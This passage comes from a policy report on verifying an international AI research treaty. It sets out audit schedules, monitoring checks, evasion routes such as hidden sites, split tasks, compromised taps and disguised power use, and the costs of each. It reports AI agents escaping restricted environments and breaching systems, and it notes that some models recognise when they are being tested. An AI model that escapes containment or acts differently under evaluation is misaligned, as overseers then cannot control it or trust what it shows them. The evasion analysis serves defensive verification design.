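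These figures are only a rough guide to research progress. The test tasks usually have a clear goal and a scoring method, whereas a researcher also has to choose which question is worth asking. An agent that can work for longer still has to wait for its experiments to run. New models also arrive in jumps, so 60 days may bring a large improvement or none. The figures measure what AI can do in general, while a treaty partner cares about the lead a cheater gains over everyone else.

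It is also unclear how much AI is speeding up AI research. Agents already do much of the work at Anthropic and OpenAI, but as of August Epoch AI's benchmarks had shown no matching speedup in capabilities. Both could be true if computing power or human judgement now limits the pace. Designers do not need to settle this question if they base audit intervals on how long a violation takes to produce something useful.

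### The IAEA's timeliness goals

Nuclear inspectors already set their intervals this way. The IAEA estimates a conversion time for each kind of material, meaning the time a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a nuclear explosive. It then sets a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should be able to detect that material has gone missing. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* gives these values:

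| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For metal, the goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish the parts before the next inspection was due. The IAEA accepts that risk for the most dangerous material. The goals are also tied to a set amount, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, and the agency does not aim for the same certainty about smaller amounts.

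The equivalent for AI research would be the time from the start of forbidden work to a result that the prover can keep. It varies enormously at the example site:

| Forbidden work | Accelerators used | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment of 10²¹ operations | One pod of 250 | Under 3 hours |
| The same experiment | One server of 8 | 3.5 days |
| 100 such experiments | 100 | About a month |
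| A training run of 10²⁵ operations | All 10,000 | About a month |
| The same training run | The 2,000 declared for experiments | About five months |

No practical schedule of inspections can catch a single three-hour experiment before it ends. For the research program and the large training run, a weekly audit is a reasonable starting point because it gives the verifier several chances to detect either one before it is complete. This assumes that one stolen experiment matters little but 100 matter a great deal. The parties would have to agree on that assumption, much as the IAEA set threshold amounts for plutonium.

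They would also have to revise the interval. War on the Rocks points out that more efficient algorithms change the relationship between computing power and capability. If a better method halves the operations needed for the same result, the time available to catch a violation halves too.

### Reasons to wait

Cankaya's main reason for keeping old records is that better software can search them again, and OpenAI's review is evidence that this works. OpenAI's staff began rereading the logs after its agents had left the Medicare portal, and the review also found the bushfire case. The company has notified more than 100 organisations. It is going through the records "month by month", according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, and expects to find more cases.

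Rereading on this scale is slow and takes a great deal of computing power, so a treaty verifier would have to choose what to reread. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes and uses around 7,000 AI chips, equivalent to 70 percent of the example site.

Delaying the audit also protects the prover, because news of a surge in military use is much less useful to a rival three months later. An occasional verdict covering a whole period gives a sabotaged device fewer chances to leak secrets than a constant stream of alarms would.

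A later audit should produce fewer false alarms than a real-time check because the auditor has more evidence. A month after agent 2071 finishes its attention kernel, for example, the auditor may be able to tell from the log whether a training run has loaded it. A real-time inspector would have to judge each record as it arrived, and the example site produces about 216 million records a day. Even one false alarm per million records would mean more than 200 false alarms a day.

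Security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones, according to *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

### Reasons to check live

A live check can stop an experiment before it yields a result, and OpenAI's upgraded monitoring shows how much time this might save. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* describes the company's simulation of the Hugging Face incident. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their restricted environment. In the real incident, that point came more than 30 hours before the break-in. When a model reached the live internet in September, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

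These are OpenAI's own claims, and the simulation tested the system on an attack that its designers knew about. The September case is better evidence because nobody had scripted it. But the monitors examine conversations, tool use and patterns inside the model, and no rival government will be allowed to see any of these in real time.

The prover could run such a monitor itself and log every alarm along with its response. The verifier would later sample those entries and check that the monitor had covered all the agents. This would help against agents that act without permission, but until the verifier audited the records, the monitor would do little against a government that wanted the forbidden research and ignored the alarms.

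Live monitoring also uses computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the overhead of one real-time safety system from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a more intensive analysis only on what the check flagged.

A foreign verifier can run some light checks of its own without reading any content:

- Missing commitments. If the prover pads the log so that hashes arrive at a constant rate, a gap is obvious within a minute.
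- Unapproved models. When a server loads a set of weights, attested software can hash them and compare the result with the agreed list.
- Excess traffic. A pod at the example site normally sends about 75 megabits a second, so the parties might set a limit of 100.
- Unregistered jobs. The scheduler can report any large training job that is not on the register.
- Tampering. Seals, cameras and failed attestation reports can all trigger an alarm.

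Each real-time check has gaps that slower checks have to cover. A prover who used only the spare 25 megabits a second on one pod's link could move a one-terabyte model in under four days without crossing the limit. To catch this, the verifier would have to notice that a day's traffic included data the logged work did not explain.

Software could also block some violations, for example by preventing unregistered jobs from starting. Srikumar and Nguyen argue, however, that such limits work only against predicted failures, and that monitoring is needed for the rest.

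### A schedule for the example site

The example site could combine checks at four speeds. The deadlines and sample sizes are illustrative.

| Check | What it covers | What the verifier receives | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live alarms, within a minute | Missing hashes, unapproved models, excess traffic, unregistered jobs, tampering | The type of alarm and the pod | The pod starts no new jobs, and the prover has an hour to explain |
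| Daily reconciliation | Hourly totals of computing time, power and traffic, and the settings of every job of at least 10²¹ operations | Whether each pod stayed within its limits | Auditors take extra samples from that pod |
| Weekly sampling | 700 random records, replayed and judged | How many passed, failed or remained unclear | A second review within two days, then the agreed steps of disclosure |
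| Rereading every three months | 30,000 records from earlier weeks, and all earlier unclear cases, with newer software | One verdict for the period | The same steps, however old the violation is |

The live limits need some tolerance. Testing the traffic of 40 pods every minute means 57,600 tests a day, and an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about six false alarms a day. Raising an alarm only when traffic stays over the limit for several minutes would remove most of them if the errors were brief.

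Under this schedule, a pod that loaded an unapproved model would set off an alarm almost at once. Forbidden research by an approved model would take an average of two weeks to find if it made up one record in 1,000. At one record in 10,000, the weekly samples would take about 15 weeks on average to find it. The quarterly rereading would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those records, provided that the inspector recognised it.

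## How a state or developer could get around the log

A state or developer that wants to do forbidden research could run it on machines the log doesn't cover, leave it out of a monitored machine's records, describe it falsely, tamper with the recording equipment, or wait until that equipment is off. People could also take ideas from permitted work and develop them where no machine keeps a record.

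| Way around the log | What the prover would need | Trace it leaves | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites or devices | Untracked chips, electricity and discreet staff | Purchases, heat, power use, people who know | Chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Unlogged work on declared machines | Spare capacity | Unexplained computing time, power or traffic | Reconciliation, bandwidth limits between pods |
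| False labels or split tasks | Records that look innocent one by one | Shared code, data and task-givers | Sampling by computing time, reading related tasks together |
| Compromised recorders or keys | Access to the equipment or its supply chain | Broken seals, disagreement with other instruments | Recorders from separate suppliers, random inspection |
| Outages presented as accidents | A believable fault | The gap itself, and an unusual number of faults | Backup recorders, a limit on unlogged hours, extra audits |
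| Ideas developed offline | People who understand the permitted work | Notes, conversations, unexpectedly capable models | Interviews, review of new training methods, model tests |

The importance of each of these depends on how much work it could hide. The example site's unexplained remainder of 100 accelerators could run about 100 experiments of 10²¹ operations each in a month, but would need eight years for a single training run of 10²⁵ operations.

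### Undeclared sites and devices

A secret site would need about 800 accelerators and nearly a megawatt of power to finish a run of 10²⁵ operations within a year. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 8,000 accelerators and 9.5 megawatts in the same time, which is close to the size of the example site.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe how governments might find such a place from its energy use, customs records, large payments for hardware or satellite images of its heat. They also describe a way to evade each method, so they recommend combining several.

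Small experiments are much easier to hide. One server with eight accelerators draws about 10 kilowatts and could run about 100 experiments a year, each using 10²¹ operations. Scher considers a cluster of this size effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

Untraced chips could also add up to a large site. Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, which would leave 15,000 untraced in a country with a million. That is 150 times the example site's unexplained remainder, so better chip tracking would probably help the verifier more than refining the balance at a site it already monitors.

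### Unlogged work on declared machines

Bandwidth limits between pods make it hard to hide a large training run at a monitored site, and power readings may offer a second check. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. The software was tested on five-minute stretches of simulated readings from a site that claimed to be doing inference. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs.

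They then tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one hid a large share of the runs. Its strongest form went undetected in 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but a full day of readings exposed 87 percent of the runs, with about one false alarm per 1,000 days of honest use. Training with the disguise also took 93 percent more computing power to reach the same result. That figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters and may differ for a frontier model.

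The software looks for one dominant run. It still worked when that run used only a fifth of the computing equipment's power, which would be about 2,000 accelerators at the example site. But the simulated site always had eight smaller training jobs in the background, and the researchers set the alarm to ignore them. At the example site, the permitted experiments might also trigger the alarm.

To detect small experiments, the verifier has to reduce the unexplained remainder. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might reveal the chips' clock speed, which a power meter cannot measure. A trustworthy reading of the power a chip uses for anything other than calculation would lower their most favourable limit on hidden work from 5.9 to 3.0 percent of capacity. If that limit applied directly to the example site, 3 percent would still be 300 accelerators.

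### False labels and split tasks

A prover could hide far more work by labeling it falsely than by keeping it within the unexplained remainder, because the computing time, power and traffic would all be accounted for. The example site has 2,000 accelerators for declared experiments, enough to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in five months. A single run of that length would be hard to disguise from auditors who examine every large job, but the prover could divide a research program into jobs too small for individual review.

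The verifier can respond by sampling accelerator-hours instead of jobs. A hundred experiments of 10²¹ operations each take about 70,000 accelerator-hours, or 5 percent of the site's declared experiment time in a month. If auditors pick 60 accelerator-hours at random from that declared time and inspect the job running in each, they have about a 95 percent chance of inspecting at least one job from the forbidden program, however finely its work is divided.

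Auditors might still fail to recognise a fragment of a forbidden project, because it may look harmless by itself. Scher also warns that people or AI models could disguise their work to fool the software that classifies it. Inspectors should therefore read each sampled job together with others that share its code, data or original task-giver. If the size threshold for individual review applies to the whole group, splitting the work does not help the prover avoid that review, provided inspectors can find the connections.

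### Compromised recorders and keys

A compromised tap could misreport the traffic of one pod, which has 250 accelerators. Those accelerators could run about 260 experiments of 10²¹ operations each in a month, but would need just over three years for a run of 10²⁵ operations. If all 40 taps shared a flaw, the whole site could complete that run in a month. Two taps from separate suppliers on each link would protect against a shared flaw better than two identical ones.

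The false record would also have to agree with every other instrument. A busy pod draws about 300 kilowatts, which a 3 percent error in the site's main meter could hide, but a separate meter on each pod would show that a supposedly idle pod was working. In any later audit, the prover would also have to produce convincing data that matches the false hashes. Other checks have to compensate for flaws in the protected hardware, and witnesses guard against a prover who shows different logs to different readers.

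### Outages presented as accidents

The example site would probably have about eight tap failures a year. Without backup taps, a two-day repair would leave 12,000 accelerator-hours unrecorded, enough for 17 experiments of 10²¹ operations each, or nearly 140 a year across all eight failures. If jobs had to pause after 700 unlogged accelerator-hours, each failure would allow only one such experiment. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 7 million unlogged accelerator-hours, equivalent to losing the entire site's records for a month.

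The number of outages is evidence too. If failures are independent and average eight a year, an honest site has less than a 1 percent chance of 16 or more in a year. But it has a 28 percent chance of ten or more, so a prover who staged two extra failures a year would not stand out. The verifier has to look at what else happened during each gap, such as whether power use stayed high after the scheduler marked the pod idle.

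### Ideas that leave in someone's head

An engineer could read the results of a permitted safety experiment, notice a way to train a better successor model, and work out the details with colleagues on a whiteboard. The log would still be complete and accurate, and the agents would have broken no rule.

People can come up with ideas offline without accelerators, but they need accelerators to test them, so offline work becomes more dangerous when those people also have undeclared chips. A few people would work more slowly than thousands of agents, although one good idea might be enough.

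The safeguards have to focus on people and on the models that eventually appear:

- *Contact with researchers.* Under Article IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), each country would stay in touch with domestic researchers in neighbouring fields, tell them which work is restricted and punish violations.
- *Controlled workplaces.* Scher suggests that high-risk researchers could work in secure rooms without personal devices. This would make it harder to take out files, but they would still remember what they had read.
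- *Signed statements.* At least five employees from different divisions could regularly declare that they know of no forbidden research. This is cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary.
- *Model tests.* If a new model is much more capable than its declared training would explain, someone may have used a forbidden method. Such a result could only justify further investigation, because researchers cannot yet predict capabilities well and some models recognise when they are being tested. A model that the prover keeps secret would escape the test altogether.

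Criminal penalties would discourage private researchers. Scher speculates that they might reduce total effort on frontier research to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. The penalties would do little if the government had ordered the work.

### How well several checks work together

Suppose that reconciliation, attestation and random audits each catch a violation half the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that a violation escapes all three is

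0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent.

Now suppose that 30 percent of violations exploit a weakness common to all three checks, so none of the checks can catch them. Even if each check still catches half of all violations, about 32 percent now escape all three. A fourth check with the same weakness would lower this only to about 30 percent, whereas adding a fourth independent check to three independent ones would lower the share that escapes from 12.5 percent to about 6. If the common weakness accounts for every failure, half of all violations escape the three checks, the same share that would escape one.

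Reconciliation, attestation and audits share a weakness because they cover only declared machines, so a secret site escapes all three. Using the same AI model for every inspection would create another shared weakness. When adding a check, a designer should therefore choose one that does not have the same weaknesses as the others, even if it is less accurate.

In the simulated power test, the average five-minute observation had a 27 percent chance of detecting training that used the best disguise. Over a day of 288 such observations, 13 percent of runs still escaped detection, because some runs were almost invisible in every observation. If the observations had been independent, practically no run would have escaped. Nearly all of the runs that escaped would have done so however long the test continued.

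### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be the most effective way to find secret projects. Both can provide evidence about sites, people and conversations that no log covers.

Financial regulation offers a precedent for paying informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The firm paid $415 million to settle, and the informants received $83 million.

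Those informants could rely on their own government for protection, but someone who exposes a secret state project may have to flee their government. Scher therefore proposes anonymous channels and asylum for informants and their families. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews, because a determined state might block other contact with the verifier.

A project is harder to keep secret when more people are involved. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, a project with 500 people would have less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret for that year. With 50 people the chance would be about 60 percent, and with five it would be 95 percent. These rates are only illustrative, and a government could select its most loyal staff. But Scher notes that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a project still needs computing power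 but no longer needs human experts, which makes small teams more practical. Whistleblowers may therefore be least useful against automated research, the kind that the log is meant to control.

Intelligence agencies can look for chip rentals and unusual hiring, and they can intercept messages. Arms-control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own surveillance and prohibited interference with it, and an AI agreement could do the same. However, Baker and colleagues point out that third parties struggle to check intelligence findings. A government may also refuse to reveal its source. The agreement could let that government request an inspection instead, so that other countries could judge what the inspectors found.

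### Whether a cheater can stay hidden

Optimists stress that a covert cheater has to escape detection every time. Sceptics answer that the cheater can rehearse on copies of the equipment and blame any failure on faults. Baker and colleagues give the optimists some support, because for every implementation problem they identified, including various evasion tactics, they found a plausible answer.

Rehearsal is most useful against fixed equipment and known software. A prover cannot rehearse against a future random sample, software that nobody has written yet, or a colleague's decision to talk, so these safeguards deserve extra weight in the design. A verifier would probably detect a large hidden run at a declared site, because the run would last for weeks and affect many instruments at once. Small experiments are easier to hide because they give the verifier fewer chances to detect them, especially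 on an undeclared server.

No published test appears to have pitted attackers against a complete system of logs, taps and audits. The available results cover individual parts. In the power simulation, for example, the same researchers designed both the detector and the eight disguises used against it. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for exercises in which one team proposes a way to hide a training run or data center, another identifies a check that would catch it, and the first team then looks for a way around that check.

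### Evidence that governments ignore

Detection deters cheating only if other governments act on it. If three independent checks catch 87.5 percent of violations but governments respond to only 30 percent of those, the chance of punishment is about 26 percent. Under Cankaya's deterrence rule, the penalty would then have to be nearly four times the expected gain. If governments responded to every case, it would only have to be slightly more than the gain.

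Governments may ignore signs of a violation because the evidence is ambiguous, the violator is an ally, or a public accusation could threaten an agreement they want to keep. In several failures that Plan A imagines, the monitoring works, but officials explain away the warnings or defer too much to the companies they regulate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to demand a short-notice inspection that the inspected country may not refuse, but according to Scher, no member has ever used this right.

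Sending the audit verdict to several governments at once would make it harder for one of them to suppress it. The agreement could also make the first responses automatic, such as extra samples or an inspection within a fixed number of days. More serious penalties should require a decision by several parties, since a mistaken accusation can do great harm, as the false claims about Iraq's weapons did in 2003. Baker and colleagues recommend shared approval for enforcement to protect against abuse. But this rule would also let a reluctant government block a justified penalty, so the parties should at least require any government that votes against a penalty to publish its reasons.

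## What logging costs

A log for the example site would cost money in four ways. The prover has to store the records, recording may slow the machines, someone has to read the samples, and the guards, inspectors and technicians need salaries. Storage would cost the least, while salaries and lost computing time would cost much more.

At $30,000 per H100 chip, the price Baker and colleagues use, the site's 10,000 accelerators cost $300 million. Cankaya's ceiling of 10 percent of the hardware's cost would be $30 million, and his ideal of 1 percent would be $3 million. In his research note on network taps, he sets a stricter ceiling of 5 percent.

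### Storing the records

The agents generate 1.5 million tokens a second, or about 0.5 terabytes of text a day at roughly four bytes per token. Their prompts average 5,400 tokens each and add 4.7 terabytes, including any tool outputs the agents read. Code changes and job records might add 10 megabytes per agent.

Saved states, which are copies of a model partway through training, take up far more space. An auditor needs them to replay part of a run. If the site runs 70 experiments a day and each saves ten states of 40 gigabytes, they add 28 terabytes a day.

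Cankaya and colleagues give a price of about €500 for a 28-terabyte disk in early 2026, or roughly $20 a terabyte.

| Record | Terabytes a day | Disks for one year | Disks for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' answers | 0.5 | $3,800 | $19,000 |
| Prompts and tool outputs | 4.7 | $34,000 | $170,000 |
| Code changes and job records | 0.3 | $2,200 | $11,000 |
| Saved states | 28 | $204,000 | $1 million |
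| All of the above | 33.5 | $245,000 | $1.2 million |
| One full 400-gigabit link, for comparison | 4,320 | $32 million | $158 million |

These prices cover a single copy on bare disks. The prover would also need a second copy in another building, along with servers, power and replacement disks. If these additions quadruple the price, one year of records costs about $1 million and five years about $4.9 million.

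The last row assumes that someone records every byte on a link running at full capacity in one direction. Even with a 200-byte wrapper around every token, the answers from all the site's agents would fill only 0.6 percent of that link. Much of the other traffic may be repetitive. For example, if a server loads the same model weights every morning, the prover can store the weights once and log each load.

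In a deliberately high estimate, Cankaya and colleagues put the cost of disks to store a year's plaintext from a site with 100,000 accelerators at about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Disks for five years of plaintext would cost about 4 percent of the price of the accelerators alone.

Commitments take little storage because a hash is 32 bytes long, however much data it covers. At one hash per record and 2,500 records a second, the verifier could fit five years of the site's hashes on half of one disk. But separate hashes for every token would take eight times as much space as the text itself. At the other extreme, if one hash covered a month of traffic, checking it would require recomputing the whole month.

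### What US agencies and stock exchanges keep

The US government found that requiring too much data can make a logging rule unworkable. Its 2021 memorandum M-21-31 included the 72-hour packet-capture requirement for federal agencies. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, issued by the White House budget director (Vought, 2026), withdrew that memorandum because keeping vast amounts of log data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memorandum requires agencies to be able to search their logs for at least six months and retrieve them for a year.

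The new standard would be too loose for a treaty. Its highest level requires an agency to inventory only 95 percent of a system's equipment and collect logs from 95 percent of that inventory. At the example site, this could leave almost 1,000 accelerators unrecorded. An agency looking for intruders may accept such gaps, but under a treaty, a dishonest prover could choose which machines to leave out.

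A treaty could still set a 72-hour window for keeping raw traffic. During that time, the prover would make a compact record, check that it reproduces the verifier's hashes, and delete the raw copy. Three days of traffic from a full 400-gigabit link would take up 13 petabytes, or about $260,000 worth of disks.

Businesses already pay to capture traffic where the law requires records. Cankaya links the German stock exchange's use of capture devices to MiFID II, European trading rules that require timestamped evidence. He also reports that about 100 US telecommunications providers use one company's probe for court-ordered wiretaps. These systems show that the capture equipment is affordable. But domestic regulators with legal power over the owner oversee them, so their cost does not include foreign guards, sealed audit rooms or duplicate devices from rival suppliers.

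### When to regenerate data instead of storing it

The easiest data to regenerate is the wrapper around each token. Software can rebuild it from the tokens and a few settings, which would reduce the storage needed for answers from 26 terabytes a day to 0.5. However, the rebuilt packets have to match the tap's hashes exactly, and ordinary operating systems may divide the same data into packets differently each time. Cankaya says custom networking software can prevent this, citing research that is not yet public.

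Whether it is cheaper to store saved states or regenerate them depends on how often auditors ask for them. Storing the ten states from one experiment for the life of the disks costs about $32, including the second copy and servers. Repeating an experiment of 10²¹ operations takes about 700 accelerator-hours, or $1,400 at an illustrative $2 an hour. Regeneration is cheaper if auditors ask for fewer than about one experiment in 44. Storage is still safer, because a repeated training run may not match the original hash.

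The prover has to store any data that cannot be regenerated, such as a web page that has since changed, a person's instructions or the measured time of a speed test.

### Slower work

In 2022, Ahmad and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 6.3 percent from HardLog's audit device on programs such as the Firefox browser, the SQLite database and the 7-Zip compression tool. The average is a geometric mean, and individual programs could have slowed much more.

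Logging every event immediately is slow mainly because sending small messages one at a time is inefficient. On the machines used to test HardLog, sending one 512-byte block over USB took 90 microseconds, while sending 2,000 blocks together took about 4,400 microseconds, or about 2.2 microseconds each. HardLog therefore groups its routine entries.

The 6.3 percent figure is a reasonable first estimate for the servers that run agent software, since agents also open files and start programs. It is probably too high for the accelerators, which can calculate for long periods without involving the operating system. A 90-microsecond delay at the start would hardly affect an hours-long training job. But if the whole site slowed by 6.3 percent, the loss would equal 630 accelerators, worth $19 million. A pilot should therefore measure the slowdown on real research agents before the parties agree on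 a budget.

Confidential computing causes delay for a different reason than HardLog does, so HardLog's result is little help in estimating it. The processor and accelerator have to encrypt the data they exchange, so jobs that exchange many small pieces of data should slow down more than long calculations inside the chip. A 5 percent slowdown across the whole site would cost $15 million, or $150,000 if the parties used confidential computing on only 1 percent of the accelerators.

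The gateway's fixed release schedule also slows traffic, and Cankaya and colleagues mention delays of 10 to 100 milliseconds. An agent at the example site waits 12 seconds for a 600-token answer, so a delay of 100 milliseconds in each direction would add less than 2 percent to its wait. The accelerators could serve other agents during the delay.

### Reading the records

In an October 2026 proposal, METR estimated that full sweeps of a laboratory's records would use about 400 million input tokens a minute. The example site's agents write 90 million tokens a minute, less than a quarter of that.

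The compute needed to read logged tokens depends on the inspector's model. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to read each token. At the example site's assumed speed, one accelerator could read about 2,000 tokens a second.

| Material | Tokens a minute | Accelerators to read everything | Accelerators to read 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's answers | 90 million | 750 | 8 |
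| METR's full sweep | 400 million | 3,300 | 33 |
| The site's answers and prompts | 900 million | 7,500 | 75 |

The accelerators needed to read every answer would cost $22.5 million, while those needed to read a 1 percent sample would cost about $240,000. But an inspector usually needs the prompt to judge what an answer was for, and in Cankaya's auditing environment three separate clusters have to read the same material. Reading 1 percent of both prompts and answers would therefore take 225 accelerators, worth $6.8 million. Much of this reading may be unnecessary, because an agent's prompts often repeat the conversation so far and software could read each passage only once.

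A 1 percent sample is about 65 million records a month, compared with 3,000 in the earlier example of a monthly audit. The larger sample would be useful mainly for catching rare violations. If a prover scattered 200 forbidden requests through the month, the 1 percent sample would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one, while the audit of 3,000 would have less than one chance in 10,000.

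Human review would then become the bottleneck. At the error rates assumed for the smaller audit, the inspector agent would produce 650,000 false alarms a month, and a second automated review would leave 6,500 of them for people to check. At half an hour per alarm, that would require about 20 full-time reviewers.

### Guards, inspectors and evaluators

A guard post staffed day and night needs about five people, so two posts would need ten. If each guard costs $100,000 a year, that is $1 million a year. Ten inspectors and technicians at $300,000 each would add $3 million. These numbers are illustrative, and they cover only the verifier's staff, since the prover already has to guard its own building.

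The size of outside evaluation teams at AI companies gives some idea of how many staff technical work needs. Anthropic has given six METR researchers laptops, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will spend those two person-years assessing four claims about whether models could secretly act against their developers.

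Qualified staff may be harder to find than money. METR said in August that it had raised $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. But Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers. A treaty verifier would need people with similar skills whom both governments would allow into the data center.

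### Testing the 10 percent target

Cankaya estimates that taps on the links between a data center and the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to the data center's cost, and that sampling the faster traffic inside would add about 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The example site needs taps on all 40 pods, plus spares and units for destructive testing, so its taps would probably cost more than the first estimate. The table assumes $20,000 for each tap, including its cabinet and battery.

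The site also needs protection against hidden signals. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* describes a combination of enclosures, sensors, jamming, inspections and physical security. It estimates that the materials would cost less than 1 percent as much as the monitored cluster.

| Item | Cost over five years | Share of accelerator cost |
|---|---|---|
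| 70 taps | $1.4 million | 0.5% |
| Protection against hidden signals | Up to $3 million | 1.0% |
| Auditing environment with 24 accelerators | $1 million | 0.3% |
| Two copies of five years' records | $4.9 million | 1.6% |
| Computing time lost to weekly 43-minute memory wipes | $1.3 million | 0.4% |
| Ten guards, ten inspectors and technicians | $20 million | 6.7% |
| Total | $31.6 million | 10.5% |

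On these assumptions, the example site slightly exceeds Cankaya's 10 percent ceiling. Without salaries, the cost falls to 3.9 percent, which would also meet his stricter ceiling of 5 percent. He does not say whether staff costs count toward the target. Even without salaries, this site seems unlikely to meet the 1 percent ideal, because protection against hidden signals could alone cost that much.

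The total assumes no general slowdown, and each 1 percent of slowdown would add $3 million. Installation should add less, since taking the whole site out of service for a day to fit the taps would cost about $160,000 in lost time. But if slow disks made the weekly memory wipe take 24 hours, it would cost $43 million over five years, more than everything in the table combined.

The total also leaves out the cost of developing the equipment. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively little spent on parts. A device that could withstand a hostile government would need much more testing.

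Larger sites would meet the 10 percent target more easily, because they would not need proportionally more guards and inspectors. A site with 100,000 accelerators and twice the staff would spend about 5.2 percent. Smaller sites could share inspectors, but each would still need its own guards. An agreement could therefore reduce costs by concentrating monitored research in a few large data centers.
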